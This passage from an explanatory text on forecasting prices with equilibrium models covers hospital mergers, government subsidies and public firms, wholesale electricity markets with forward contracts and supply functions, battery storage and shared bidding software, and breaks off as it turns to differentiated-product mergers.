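Vita and Sacher used a merger in Santa Cruz, California, to check whether non-profit hospitals exploit weak competition. In March 1990 Dominican, a non-profit hospital, bought the city's only other hospital, a for-profit, and soon converted it into a nursing home and rehabilitation center. The deal was too small to require advance notice to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies. Dominican's only remaining competitor in the county was Watsonville Community, a locally sponsored non-profit of the kind that should be least inclined to exploit its position.

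Vita and Sacher compared both hospitals with 16 similar ones elsewhere in California. Relative to that group, the price of an admission rose by about $1,005 at Dominican and $672 at Watsonville, or roughly 23% and 17% of each hospital's average price from 1986 to 1996. The estimates are imprecise, and both fall just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. An earthquake five months before the deal also makes it harder to isolate the merger's effect. Better care is unlikely to explain the increases, because spending per admission did not rise measurably compared with the other hospitals. If non-profit ownership held prices down, replacing a for-profit owner with a non-profit one should have lowered them.

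Later studies had better data on prices. *Two Hospital Mergers on Chicago's North Shore* (Haas-Wilson and Garmon, 2009) used the prices that insurers had actually paid. It found a large price increase after Evanston Northwestern Healthcare bought Highland Park Hospital in January 2000, but none after two hospitals in nearby Waukegan merged a month later. Tenn studied the merger of the Sutter and Summit hospitals in the San Francisco Bay Area and found that Summit's price increase was among the largest at any comparable hospital in California. Tenn's estimates ranged from 28% to 44%, according to the blog Healthcare Economist.

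Assuming that hospitals seek profit would have correctly predicted the direction of the price change in three of these four mergers. The four mergers aren't a random sample, because the FTC chose the Chicago ones for close study. The hospitals might also have raised prices to do more good, but Capps, Carlton and David (2017), in *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits*, found no evidence for that in Californian data from 2001 to 2011. When competition fell, non-profits were no more likely than for-profits to provide more charity care.

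Aims can also change after a forecast. In *United States v. Long Island Jewish Medical Center* (1997), the federal District Court for the Eastern District of New York allowed two non-profit hospitals two miles apart to merge, and dismissed an economist's forecast of a 20% price rise as "totally speculative". The judge believed that both boards had good intentions, but gave non-profit status "only limited and non-determinative effect" because different people could later take over the board. The court relied more on the other hospitals nearby and on the bargaining power of insurers.

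### Power producers that want market share

A private company may also want something other than profit. *Nash equilibrium for coupling of CO2 allowances and electricity markets* (Bossy, Maïzi and Pourtallier, 2018) assumes that each power producer tries to sell as much as possible, but never offers a unit for less than its marginal cost. Lowering an offer cannot reduce a producer's sales, so a producer can do no better than to offer every unit at marginal cost, the lowest price the model allows, whatever its rivals do. This is called a dominant strategy, and it makes the equilibrium much easier to reach because managers do not need to predict their rivals' offers.

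Other sets of offers can be equilibria, but all lead to the same price and the same sales for each producer. In a longer version of the model, *Game theory analysis for carbon auction market through electricity market coupling* (2018), Bossy and colleagues say they know of no such result for profit-maximizing producers under the same conditions.

If the firms in the example market want market share, each makes 33.3 units and the price is 33.3 instead of 50. A merger doesn't change this, because the new owner still offers every unit at marginal cost. In data from before the merger, these firms would look the same as profit-seeking firms that take the price as given, but a merger of those firms would raise the price by 26.7. An analyst who sees a price equal to marginal cost could therefore forecast that increase or none, depending on what the analyst assumes the firms want.

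Bossy and colleagues built their model to help design carbon markets, where the effect of allowance costs on price and output also depends on the producers' aims. Suppose each unit of power needs emission allowances that cost 15. In the example, the price of power rises by 10 and output falls by 10 units if firms want market share, while both changes are 7.5 if they want profit.

The assumption that producers seek market share is based on the French electricity sector, where producers often use the spot market to meet peak demand, and not on an analysis of bids. In Texas, large companies held back power when an outage gave them more influence over the price, which a producer that wanted market share would have had no reason to do. Without evidence from the market in question, profit seems the better starting assumption for a large private generator.

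### A government that sets a rule first

A government often acts before the firms do, for example by setting a tax, a subsidy or a limit on emissions. In that case the analyst solves the model in reverse order, a method called backward induction. The analyst first finds the firms' equilibrium under each rule the government might choose, then finds the rule whose equilibrium the government likes best.

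Suppose the government in the example pays a subsidy of s per unit to whoever produces it. Each firm's best response becomes (100 + s − the other's output)/3, so in equilibrium each makes (100 + s)/4 units. The government wants the largest total surplus, which is what buyers gain plus what firms earn, after taxes and subsidies are netted out. If each firm makes q units, total surplus is 200q − 3q². The government's problem is therefore:

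choose s to maximize 200q − 3q², given that q = (100 + s)/4

The condition after the comma is the firms' equilibrium. In larger models, this condition may consist of thousands of equations and inequalities, one set for each firm. Mathematicians call the whole problem a mathematical program with equilibrium constraints. In this example, total surplus is largest when q is 33.3, which requires a subsidy of 33.3.

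Total output rises from 50 to 66.7, the efficient level, and the price falls from 50 to 33.3. The subsidy costs the government about 2,222. Buyers gain 972 and the firms earn 1,458 more, so after subtracting the cost of the subsidy, total surplus rises by only 208, from 3,125 to 3,333. If raising the money harms the rest of the economy by more than about 9% of the amount raised, this subsidy does more harm than good, though a smaller one might still help.

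The government also has to be right about the firms' aims. If the firms want market share, they already produce the efficient amount without a subsidy. Paying them 33.3 per unit would raise output to 88.9 and reduce total surplus to 2,963, which is lower than the surplus with two profit-seeking firms and no subsidy.

Backward induction also rules out empty threats. A government might threaten to close both plants unless the firms halve their prices, but if closing them would hurt the government too, the firms have no reason to believe the threat. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, every player's plan is a best response from each point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach. *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (1983) uses this kind of equilibrium in a three-stage game, where the government moves first, to explain why countries subsidize research and exports.

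### A government that owns a firm

A government can also compete in the market by owning a firm. Economists call a market with both public and private firms a mixed oligopoly. The usual argument for a public firm, as *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises* explains, is that the government can use it to regulate the market because the firm aims to improve social welfare.

Suppose the government owns one of the two firms in the example and tells it to maximize total surplus. The public firm expands until its marginal cost equals the price, so its best response is (100 − the private firm's output)/2. The private firm's best response doesn't change. The public firm makes 40 units, the private firm makes 20, and the price falls from 50 to 40. Total surplus rises from 3,125 to 3,200.

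The split of production is wasteful because the last unit costs 40 at the public plant and 20 at the private one. If each plant made 30 units, the same output would cost 900 instead of 1,000. The public firm cannot fix this by cutting its own output, since the private firm would not make up the whole difference.

This waste can outweigh the benefit of a lower price. *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly* (De Fraja and Delbono, 1989) compares four arrangements and finds that, with enough private firms, a public firm serves welfare best by maximizing profit. In the example market, three private rivals are enough. The table compares the four arrangements when every firm has one plant with the usual costs.

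| | Price, one private rival | Total surplus, one private rival | Price, three private rivals | Total surplus, three private rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms maximize profit | 50 | 3,125 | 33.3 | 3,889 |
| Public firm maximizes total surplus, all firms choose at once | 40 | 3,200 | 28.6 | 3,878 |
| Public firm maximizes total surplus and chooses first | 42.9 | 3,214 | 31.3 | 3,906 |
| Government owns all the firms | 33.3 | 3,333 | 20 | 4,000 |

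With three rivals, a public firm that pursues total surplus makes 28.6 units and each private firm makes 14.3. If the public firm pursued profit instead, each of the four firms would make 16.7. Buyers would pay more, but total surplus would rise by 11 because the firms would share production evenly.

Privatization in this model changes only the firm's aim, so it can raise total surplus even if the private owner runs the plant no better. In a mixed market, a public firm that chooses its output first does better than either alternative, because it holds its output down and leaves room for its rivals to expand. Capuano and De Feo (2009) point out that advice on privatization depends heavily on the assumed order of moves, and they let the firms in their model choose when to move. The last row of the table assumes that the government runs every plant at the same cost as a private owner, but a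 real government's costs might be higher.

### Governments that compete with each other

Suppose the two firms in the example are in different countries and sell everything they make to buyers in a third. Each government cares about its own firm's profit minus any subsidy it pays the firm, and ignores the buyers because they live elsewhere. Brander and Spencer (1984) argue in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* that export subsidies can look attractive from a national point of view in this kind of market.

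If only the first government acts, its best subsidy is about 9.5 per unit. Its firm expands to 28.6 units, the other firm cuts back to 23.8, and the price drops to 47.6. The outputs are the same as if the first firm could commit to its quantity in advance. The subsidy costs 272 and the firm's profit rises by 287, so the first country gains 15. The second country's earnings fall from 937.5 to 850.

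The second government has the same incentive. When both choose their subsidies at the same time, each pays about 9.1 per unit, each firm makes 27.3 units, and the price is 45.5. Each country earns 868 after paying for its subsidy, less than the 937.5 it would earn if neither paid one. But if one government stopped subsidizing on its own, its country would earn 854. If the two cooperated, they would tax exports instead. A tax of 20 per unit in both countries would reduce output to the level a single owner of both firms would choose, and each country would earn 1,000.

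An analyst who treated the first subsidy as the only policy change would forecast a price of 47.6 and a gain for that country. Once the second government is included as a player, the price is lower and the first country loses. The third country might also respond, for example with a tariff that captures part of the subsidy. If the firms instead sold somewhat different goods and competed on price, a subsidy could lead the rival to cut its price too, and a government might do better to tax its exports even when acting alone.

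### When a government can change its mind

The government benefits from moving first only if it cannot easily revise its choice later. Once the two firms in the subsidy example have made 33.3 units each, the efficient output already exists, and the government could save 2,222 by refusing to pay the subsidy. If the firms expect that, they will make only 25 units each.

A public firm has the same difficulty. With one private rival, it would like to announce an output of 35.7 units, so that the rival makes 21.4. But if the rival made 21.4, the public firm could then raise total surplus further by expanding to 39.3. A rival that expects this will not make 21.4 units, so the public firm again makes 40 and the rival 20. A law, a long-term contract or an independent regulator can make a promise more credible. Analysts should therefore check who can change a rule and how long a change would take.

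A government may also respond to the outcome itself. Suppose it will cap the price at 50 if the single owner of both plants ever charges more than 55. The standard forecast after the merger is a price of 60, at which the owner would earn 2,000 a month until the government imposed the cap and 1,875 a month afterwards. At 55, the owner would earn 1,969 every month. An owner who expects to stay in business for long, and who expects the cap to come soon after a breach, will charge 55 rather than 60, and the government will not have to impose the cap.

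Something similar may happen with mergers. Garmon notes that when enforcement is active, most harmful hospital mergers are blocked, or are never proposed because the hospitals expect a challenge. In 1995, North Carolina offered merging hospitals immunity from antitrust law if they accepted state regulation. Only one pair took up the offer, but Garmon thinks the offer and the authorities' defeats in court probably made other competing hospitals feel safer about merging.

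Their sense of safety would not have reliably predicted later policy. The FTC began to re-examine completed hospital mergers in 2002, including Evanston's purchase of Highland Park two years earlier. Haas-Wilson and Garmon report that an administrative judge found the purchase illegal in 2005. In 2008 Evanston accepted a remedy that required the hospitals to negotiate separately with insurers. Courts also became more receptive to challenges. In *FTC v. Promedica Health System* (2011), the court granted an injunction against ProMedica's takeover of a rival, even though ProMedica, an Ohio hospital system, was a non-profit. A forecaster who treated the rulings of the 1990s as permanent would have expected both deals to stand.

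Few studies have tested equilibrium forecasts of what governments will do. The hospital studies measure how prices changed after mergers, but they don't test whether a model could have predicted that the authorities would change course. Governments make few decisions that are similar enough to compare, and an analyst who already knows what a government did can usually find some mixture of aims that explains it. It is often more useful to solve the model for each policy the government might plausibly adopt and report the price under each. The forecast then doesn't depend on guessing what the government wants.

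## Forecasting wholesale electricity prices

In a wholesale electricity market, the owners of power stations sell to retailers, who supply homes and businesses. The main sale often takes place at an auction the day before delivery, with a separate price for each hour or half-hour. Each producer states how much it will produce at each price. The organizer adds up these offers, finds the price at which supply meets demand, and usually pays that price to every producer whose offer it accepts.

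Holmberg and Newbery (2010) point out in *The supply function equilibrium and its policy implications for wholesale electricity auctions* that price formation is much better defined in wholesale electricity markets than in most others. The rules state what each firm submits, and power from one plant is as good as power from another.

Costs are also easier to measure than in most industries, at least for plants that burn fuel. If a gas plant burns 7 units of gas per megawatt-hour and gas costs $3 a unit, its fuel costs $21 per megawatt-hour. The analyst then only has to add the cost of emission permits and some maintenance. Rivals can make the same calculation, so it is fairly reasonable to assume that producers know each other's costs.

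Demand hardly reacts to the hourly wholesale price, because most households pay a fixed retail price. Holmberg and Newbery cite estimates that a 10% price increase reduces consumption by 0.5% to 4% in the short run. Electricity is also expensive to store, so supply has to match demand at every moment. A producer's influence on the price can therefore grow from almost none at night to a great deal the next evening.

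Suppose buyers need 100 units and three firms can each make 40. Any two firms can supply only 80, so each firm is sure to sell at least 20 units, however much it charges. Economists call such a firm pivotal. If buyers need only 70 units, no firm is pivotal, although the firms and their market shares are the same. Genc (2010), in *Equilibrium Predictions in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, describes a study of New Zealand by Frank Wolak, who estimated that a supplier was pivotal more than half the time and found that pivotal suppliers asked for considerably higher prices.

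### Residual demand

To forecast what the large firms will do, an analyst needs to know their residual demand, which is the amount of power the other suppliers leave for them to sell at each price. Residual demand falls as the price rises, even if consumers don't react, because a higher price attracts imports and brings small producers into the market.

The example market can describe this situation with the same numbers as before. Suppose buyers need 100 units whatever the price, and importers supply a number of units equal to the price. At a price of 50, importers supply 50 units and leave 50 for the two large firms. At 60, they leave 40. The two firms' residual demand is therefore 100 minus the price, and the Nash equilibrium is still 25 units each. But when a large firm holds back a unit, consumption now stays the same, and a more expensive import replaces that unit.

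In *Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition*, Bushnell, Mansur and Saravia (2007) estimated how outside supply responded to price in three American markets in the summer of 1999: California, New England and PJM, which served much of Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland. High prices attract imports, but imports also lower prices, so simply comparing the two would not isolate the effect of price on imports. They therefore used only the price changes caused by changes in local demand. This works because consumers were not reacting to the wholesale price.

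A 10% higher price attracted an estimated 510 extra megawatts from outside suppliers in California, 130 in New England and 80 in PJM. Demand in PJM peaked at nearly 52,000 megawatts, so outside suppliers put very little competitive pressure on its large producers.

### Why the Cournot price is too high

The Cournot markup depends on a firm's market share and on the elasticity of residual demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity falls when the price rises by 1%. Call the share s and the elasticity e. If a firm with share s increases its output by 1%, total output rises by s percent and the price falls by s/e percent. An extra unit therefore brings in the price times (1 − s/e). Setting this equal to marginal cost gives:

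(price − marginal cost) / price = s/e

In the example market, each firm has half the sales and the elasticity at a price of 50 is 1, so the markup is half the price, or 25.

With elasticities typical of electricity, the same formula gives very large markups. If four equal firms face an elasticity of 0.3, the markup is 83% of the price, and the price is six times marginal cost. At an elasticity of 0.2, the markup would be 125% of the price, which is impossible unless marginal cost is negative. Each firm would keep cutting output until the price reached a cap or rose enough for buyers or importers to react more strongly.

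Real electricity prices are rarely as high as Cournot models predict. In *Cournot versus Supply Functions*, Willems, Rumiantseva and Weigt describe this as a known drawback of using the models in applied work, and note that analysts often deal with it by assuming that the firms have already sold part of their output.

### Forward contracts

A forward contract is a sale agreed in advance at a fixed price. Suppose each firm in the example has already sold F units this way. When it produces one more unit, the market price falls by 1, but the firm loses that 1 only on the q − F units it has yet to sell. Its condition for the best output becomes:

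price − marginal cost = q − F

If both firms have contracts for the same amount, each makes (100 + F)/4 units.

| Contracts per firm | Output per firm | Price | Marginal cost | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| 40 | 35 | 30 | 35 | −5 |

Contracts for 20 units per firm cut the price from 50 to 40. In the last row, each firm has promised 5 more units than it produces, so it has to buy those 5 in the market. It therefore wants a low price, and it lowers the price by producing some units at a loss.

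Vertical integration, in which a producer also owns a retailer, works like a forward contract when forecasting the wholesale price if the retailer has promised its customers a fixed price. F is then the amount the customers use.

Contracts lower the price the firms receive, but in 1993 the economists Blaise Allaz and Jean-Luc Vila offered a strategic reason for firms to sign them voluntarily. A firm that has sold some of its output in advance will produce more, and a rival that knows this will produce less. In the example, if only one firm signs contracts, it does best with contracts for about 9.5 units. They commit it to a higher output, as the export subsidy did when only one government paid it. If buyers pay the same price in advance as they would later, the price again falls to 47.6, and the firm gains the same 15 that the subsidizing country gained.

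The rival has the same incentive, and when both firms sign, each sells 9.1 units in advance and the price is 45.5. As with the two subsidies, both end up worse off, but neither gains by stopping alone. In *Oligopoly Equilibria in Electricity Contract Markets*, Bushnell (2005) extended the argument to any number of firms with rising marginal costs. In the example market, his formulas imply that two firms sell a third of their output in advance, while four firms sell 60%. With four firms, the contracts reduce the price from 33.3 to 25.9.

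This reasoning depends on rivals seeing the contracts, because a secret contract cannot lead a rival to produce less. It also depends on how firms compete. Holmberg and Newbery describe work showing that if firms choose prices instead of quantities, a firm may want to buy power in advance, which pushes prices up. Other work shows that firms may build fewer plants if they expect contracts to lower their profits.

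Firms may also sign contracts to reduce risk, to keep prices low enough to discourage new competitors, or because a regulator requires it. Bushnell compared the share of output that firms sell in advance in his model with the share they had committed in 1999. The model gave 81% for PJM (the actual share was 85%), 71% for New England (actual 50%) and 55% for California (actual zero). The close match in PJM is weak evidence for the strategic explanation, because most of the commitments there were left over from regulation. A forecaster can put known contracts into the model, but forecasting prices after those contracts expire requires forecasting the new contracts too.

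### Supply function equilibrium

Firms in a power auction offer a schedule of quantities at different prices, whereas the Cournot model assumes that each firm offers a fixed quantity. In a supply function equilibrium, each firm's schedule is a best response to the other firms' schedules.

Suppose firm 2 in the example, without any contracts, offers s units for every 1 in the price. If the price rises by 1, buyers take 1 unit less and firm 2 supplies s units more, so firm 1 loses 1 + s units of sales. Put the other way, firm 1 can sell one more unit by accepting a price that is lower by 1/(1 + s). In the Cournot model, it had to accept a drop of 1, because the rival's output stayed the same. Firm 1's best markup is now:

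price − q = q/(1 + s)

If firm 1 offers a schedule with the same slope, q is s times the price. Substituting this and dividing by the price gives 1 − s = s/(1 + s), or s² + s = 1, so s is 0.618. Each firm makes 27.6 units and the price is 44.7. This is between the competitive price of 33.3 and the Cournot price of 50, because each firm expects its rival to sell more if the price rises.

The two schedules do not depend on the number 100. If demand rises to 150 minus the price on a cold evening, the same schedules are still best responses to each other and give a price of 67.1. A firm can therefore submit its schedule before it knows how cold the evening will be. Klemperer and Meyer (1989), in *Supply Function Equilibria in Oligopoly under Uncertainty*, identified this flexibility as the advantage of a schedule over a fixed price or quantity.

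They also found that there can be a huge number of equilibria when demand is certain. Suppose both firms know that demand will be 100 minus the price. If each offers 30 units at a price of 40, and 2 more units for every increase of 1 in the price, neither can gain by changing its schedule, and the price is 40. With flatter or steeper schedules, the equilibrium price can be anywhere between 33.3 and 50. Each firm's schedule determines what would happen if its rival moved the price, but those other prices never occur, so the firm can choose that part of the schedule freely.

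Uncertain demand removes most of this freedom because many parts of the schedule could set the price. Suppose demand could be anything up to 200 minus the price. Solving the firms' conditions for every level of demand shows that the equilibrium price must lie between about 44.2 and 44.8 when demand is 100 minus the price. If demand has no upper limit, only the schedule with a slope of 0.618 remains an equilibrium. An earlier paper by Stephen Turnbull reached a different result for the same kind of market. *Resolving the friction between Turnbull’s (1983) and Klemperer-Meyer’s (1989) Nash equilibria* (2026) traces that result to a mathematical error.

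In a real market, demand and plant capacity are both limited. According to Genc, pivotal firms rule out the most competitive equilibria, because a pivotal firm would rather withdraw some of its plants and sell the output of the rest at the price cap. Holmberg and Newbery explain that a single equilibrium can remain if there is even a small chance that demand will exhaust the capacity of all the firms, or all but one. With many firms, the equilibrium price stays close to marginal cost until capacity is nearly exhausted, then rises steeply. They show a similar pattern on a European power exchange, where markups became noticeable only when available supply fell below about 110% of estimated demand.

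When a model has several equilibria, choosing among them can make a forecast badly wrong. In 1992 Richard Green and David Newbery used supply functions to predict prices in Britain's new electricity market. Genc reports that Catherine Wolfram later found that actual prices were much lower, and suggests this may be because Green and Newbery picked the equilibrium with the highest profits.

### Three American markets in 1999

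In the summer of 1999, California's electricity market was the least concentrated of the three that Bushnell and colleagues studied. A standard index of concentration, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares, was 620 in California, 850 in New England and nearly 1,400 in PJM. Yet there was substantial evidence that California's market was the least competitive.

The markets also differed in their contracts. In PJM, the utilities had kept their power plants and their retail customers. In New England, many utilities had sold their plants but signed long-term contracts to buy power, often from the new owners. California's utilities had almost no such contracts with the companies that bought their plants. Retail prices were largely frozen in all three markets, so a commitment to serve retail customers worked like a forward contract.

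Bushnell and colleagues calculated each large firm's marginal costs from fuel prices, plant efficiency and the cost of emission permits. They reduced each plant's capacity to allow for breakdowns and treated firms with less than 800 megawatts of capacity as price-takers. For each of 2,928 hours, they solved for the competitive price and for the Cournot price with and without the firms' retail commitments. The table gives average prices in dollars per megawatt-hour. Peak hours are 11 am to 8 pm on weekdays.

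| | Actual | Cournot with commitments | Competitive | Cournot without commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, peak | 43 | 45 | 35 | 45 |
| New England, peak | 55 | 55 | 42 | 280 |
| PJM, peak | 97 | 87 | 35 | 1,000 |
| California, off-peak | 24 | 30 | 26 | 30 |
| New England, off-peak | 29 | 33 | 32 | 86 |
| PJM, off-peak | 24 | 33 | 25 | 901 |

Without commitments, the Cournot price in PJM was at the $1,000 cap in every peak hour. This is because the estimates of residual demand imply that a firm with no commitments would sell at most about 860 megawatts at any price below the cap, while each of the three largest firms had more than 9,000 megawatts of capacity. An analyst who knew only the firms' plants and costs would have forecast peak prices at the cap in PJM and modest markups in California. With the commitments included, the model's average peak price was within about 10%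 of the actual price in all three markets.

Much of the Cournot model's success in matching average prices comes from a few very expensive hours. In PJM's peak hours, the median actual price was $33, the same as the median competitive price, while the median Cournot price was $36. The median competitive price was also closer to the actual median in New England and California. The Cournot model is therefore much better than the competitive model at explaining the high average price, which matters for the total bill, but it was no better at predicting the price in an ordinary afternoon hour.

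Bushnell and colleagues also compared the models hour by hour. Their measure of fit equals 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that always predicts a price of zero. The Cournot model with commitments scored 0.94 in California, 0.82 in New England and 0.78 in PJM, while the competitive model scored 0.92, 0.69 and 0.18. This measure gives higher scores than the usual one, which equals 0 for a model that always predicts the average price. Such a model would have scored about 0.71 here in California, so the California scores overstate how well the models fit.

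In a stricter test, the competitive prices did not significantly help to explain actual peak prices in any of the three markets once the Cournot prices were taken into account. The test rejected the competitive model in all three markets but did not reject the Cournot model. However, each firm did not necessarily produce its Cournot quantity. Outside California, the firms' actual output suggested more complicated strategies that happened to result in prices close to the Cournot prices.

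In off-peak hours, both models usually gave prices that were too high, partly because the cost estimates ignored the expense of shutting down and restarting a plant. In New England, the excess commitments of some large firms also contributed. The median Cournot price there in off-peak hours in September was $27, below the competitive median of $31, and the actual median was $26. This resembles the example in which firms with contracts for 40 units push the price below the competitive level.

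The test shows how well the models describe the firms' conduct, not how well anyone could have forecast that summer's prices. Bushnell and colleagues used each hour's actual demand and output from nuclear and hydroelectric plants. They also drew each hour's residual demand curve through the actual price and the large firms' actual output. A forecaster working in the spring would have had to predict all of these.

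In simulations by Bushnell and colleagues, removing firms' commitments raised the cost of producing power by more than 45% in both New England and PJM, mainly because expensive imports replaced cheaper local plants. This estimate compares two simulated outcomes, one of which is the extreme case of no commitments, which neither market experienced. It also assumes that firms would not sign new contracts. When the researchers instead slightly increased one firm's commitments at a time, they found that every large producer in California would have gained from having more.

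Buyers may have paid a high price in their contracts even when the wholesale price is low. Knowledge Problem's *Have Electricity Prices Risen Due to Market Power?* describes a study by Alexander MacKay and Ignacia Mercadal that found, in data from 1994 to 2016, higher markups in states that had opened their electricity industries to competition than in states that had not. The commentary objects that the study measured concentration state by state although power trades across state lines, and that transmission charges may account for some of the apparent markup. Still, the study is a reminder that an analyst who takes F as given has forecast the price of only the uncontracted power.

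### Germany in early 2006

Willems and colleagues tested whether supply functions are worth the extra work by applying a Cournot model and a supply function model to Germany in January and February 2006, with the same costs and demand. E.ON and RWE together owned about half of the country's generating capacity, and Vattenfall and EnBW owned about 15% each. The researchers treated the remaining producers as price-takers.

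Willems and colleagues did not know how much the companies had sold in advance, so they tried different amounts. In the Cournot model, they assumed that the companies had sold either none or 30% of their capacity under fixed contracts, and between 0% and 100% of their remaining output under contracts whose volume varied with production. They also assumed that small producers either responded to the price or always ran at full capacity. In the supply function model, they used the same assumptions about fixed contracts and small producers, and tried ten equilibria from the most to the least competitive. This gave 40 versions of each model.

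| | Cournot | Supply functions |
|---|---|---|
| Price variation explained by the best version | 82.5% | 83.6% |
| Contracts in the best version | 30% of capacity, plus 22% of remaining output | None |
| Small producers in the best version | Always at full capacity | Always at full capacity |
| Score of the worst version | −1.50 | 0.19 |

These scores use the ordinary measure of fit, so a negative score means the average price would have predicted prices better than the model did. Both Cournot versions without contracts had negative scores, in line with the American results.

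The best scores are weak evidence of how well either model would forecast, because Willems and colleagues chose the best version using the same prices they scored it on. With 40 versions to choose from, one is likely to fit fairly well even if its assumptions are wrong. The two best versions also make contradictory assumptions about contracts. The best supply function model assumes that the companies had sold nothing in advance, although most German power was traded in private deals and Holmberg and Newbery put typical contract cover in electricity markets at 80% to 100%. The choice of contracts and equilibrium may offset errors in the estimates of cost or demand.

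A fairer test would use January's prices to choose the version and February's to score it, or would use contract data from the companies. Without such a test, the difference between 82.5% and 83.6% is no reason to prefer supply functions.

The worst versions are more informative for a forecaster who has no prices to tune the model with. A bad guess about contracts can make a Cournot forecast badly wrong, while every version of the supply function model predicted prices better than the average price did. Willems and colleagues therefore suggest supply functions for long-term questions such as mergers, where existing contracts may not last. For short-term questions they prefer the Cournot model, because it is easier to solve and can include details such as the limits of transmission lines.

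Supply function equilibrium also seems to describe some firms better than others. Many small companies in Texas bid badly, but Sioshansi and Oren's *How Good are Supply Function Equilibrium Models* found that the largest companies' offers there roughly matched the model.

### Hydropower and the Nordic market

Norway generates most of its electricity from water, which makes costs much harder to measure. The water is free, but a reservoir owner who uses it today can't use it next month. The real cost of a unit is therefore what the owner could have earned from it later, which depends on the owner's expectations about rainfall and prices. Bushnell and colleagues took hydroelectric output as given, so their results do not show whether a model could forecast when reservoir owners will release water.

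Holmberg and Newbery describe a supply function equilibrium that Holmberg computed for 153 Norwegian hydroelectric producers, who differed in size but had the same constant marginal cost. Small producers ask for lower markups and reach full capacity at lower prices, so the large producers have fewer competitors when demand is highest. By the usual concentration index, this market is about as concentrated as one with eight equal firms, but prices in the model are lower than in the eight-firm market when demand is low and higher when demand is high. An authority that relied on the index would therefore underestimate prices when demand is high.

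This was a calculated equilibrium, which Holmberg and Newbery do not compare with actual Norwegian prices. Where individual offers are public, a regulator can learn about markups without knowing the value of the water. The regulator can work out each firm's residual demand from the offers, and the elasticity of that demand gives the most profitable markup. Holmberg and Newbery report that Wolak used this method for five large producers in California and found potential markups averaging 15% in 2000, three to five times as high as in the two previous years.

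### Batteries and shared software

Like a reservoir, a battery can store power for later, so its owner can influence prices by choosing when to sell. Suppose power is priced at 20 at midday and 80 in the evening. Each unit that batteries move from midday to evening raises the midday price by 1 and lowers the evening price by 1, with no power lost. Owners who take prices as given will move 30 units, making both prices 50. A single owner of all the batteries will move only 15, buying at 35 and selling at 65, because moving more would narrow the price gap enough to reduce total profit. Two competing owners will move 10 units each, and the evening price will be 60.

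*Bidding strategies for energy storage players in 100% renewable electricity market* (2025) uses a Cournot model of a fully renewable market. Wind and solar producers offer their power at a price near zero, so storage owners are the main players who can set the price. *The Welfare Gap of Strategic Storage* (2026) shows that when price rises linearly with demand, the harm from strategic batteries is limited and disappears as the number of competing owners grows. But if price rises increasingly steeply, as it often does when power is scarce, even one battery may cause unlimited harm.

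Forecasts also need to model market power when costs are falling. In *Optimal Capacity Investments in Oligopolistic Electricity Markets with Learning-by-Doing*, Verastegui and Pichler study firms whose future plants become cheaper as the firms gain experience. In their model, firms with market power pass on only part of the saving to buyers. Like the two storage models, this one has not yet been tested against market data.

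Evidence from Australia suggests that a forecaster may also need to consider whose software writes the bids. Australian batteries can change their offers every five minutes, and their owners usually leave this to software. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity for which the software provider is known. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) examined whether batteries with different owners but the same software behave like competitors.

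Similar bids alone would not settle this, because programs with the same design will react alike to the same news. Eschenbaum therefore estimated the value of the energy stored in each battery and looked for offers priced too high to be accepted. He lowered those offers, recalculated the market price, and checked how the change would have affected the profits of the battery's owner and of other batteries using the same software.

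In the evening peak, batteries did not make some sales that would have been profitable for their owners but would have reduced the profits of rivals with the same software. The model fit the bids best when it weighted those rivals' profits about as heavily as the battery's own. This pattern appeared only when one provider ran between roughly 30% and 70% of the battery capacity that was close to setting the price. Below 30%, batteries appeared to compete normally, and above 70% there were too few separate owners for a reliable test. Eschenbaum also tested 500 comparable groups of batteries that did not share software, and none explained the bids as well.

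The effect on prices was small. Eschenbaum estimates that it cost consumers about $5.5 million a year, but the estimate assumes that all other bids stay the same, and the number of batteries is growing quickly. The effect on a forecast could be larger in a market with fewer competitors. If the two firms in the example market let software make their decisions to maximize their joint profit, the price would be 60 instead of 50, and an analyst who counted owners would still see two independent firms.

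## Forecasting prices of manufactured goods after a merger

Analysts can calculate what a gas-fired power station spends on fuel, but usually not what a drug company spends to make one more packet of painkillers. When they forecast prices of manufactured goods, they therefore tend to infer costs from the prices firms already charge. They also have to allow for brands, because many shoppers will pay extra for the painkiller they know. Economists use the term "differentiated products" for goods that buyers see as similar but not identical.

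Manufacturers generally set a price and then supply whatever shops order, so most analysts use the Bertrand model. When products are differentiated, firms stop undercutting each other before the price reaches marginal cost, because a firm that charges a little more than its rival loses only some of its customers.

### Pricing one product or several

Suppose two firms each sell one brand, at a marginal cost of 10 per unit, and sales depend on the two prices like this:

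q1 = 100 − 2p1 + p2

q2 = 100 − 2p2 + p1

If firm 1 raises its price by 1, it earns 1 more on every unit it still sells, but it loses 2 sales and the markup on each. At its best price the gain and the loss cancel out:

q1 − 2(p1 − 10) = 0

Substituting the demand for brand 1 gives firm 1's best response, p1 = (120 + p2)/4. Firm 2's best response is p2 = (120 + p1)/4. Both equations hold when each firm charges 40, and each then sells 60 units and earns 1,800.

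Of the 2 sales that firm 1 loses when it raises its price, 1 goes to firm 2. A single owner of both brands keeps that sale and earns brand 2's markup on it, so the condition gains a term:

q1 − 2(p1 − 10) + (p2 − 10) = 0

The owner charges 55 for each brand, sells 45 units of each, and earns 2,025 per brand. The merger has raised prices by 37.5%.

The general rule has the same form. Write c1 for the marginal cost of product 1, d11 for the change in its sales when its own price rises by 1, and d21 for the change in product 2's sales. For a firm that owns only product 1, the condition is:

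q1 + (p1 − c1) × d11 = 0

For a firm that owns both products, it is:

q1 + (p1 − c1) × d11 + (p2 − c2) × d21 = 0

A firm with ten products has ten conditions, one for each product, and each condition has ten terms of this kind. The equilibrium is the set of prices at which every firm's conditions hold at once. A merger changes these equations only by adding terms. The new terms are large if many of the customers who leave one partner's product buy the other's and the other's markup is high. If a painkiller company buys a maker of breakfast syrup, the new terms are practically zero, so the forecast is no change in prices.

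### From observed prices to a forecast

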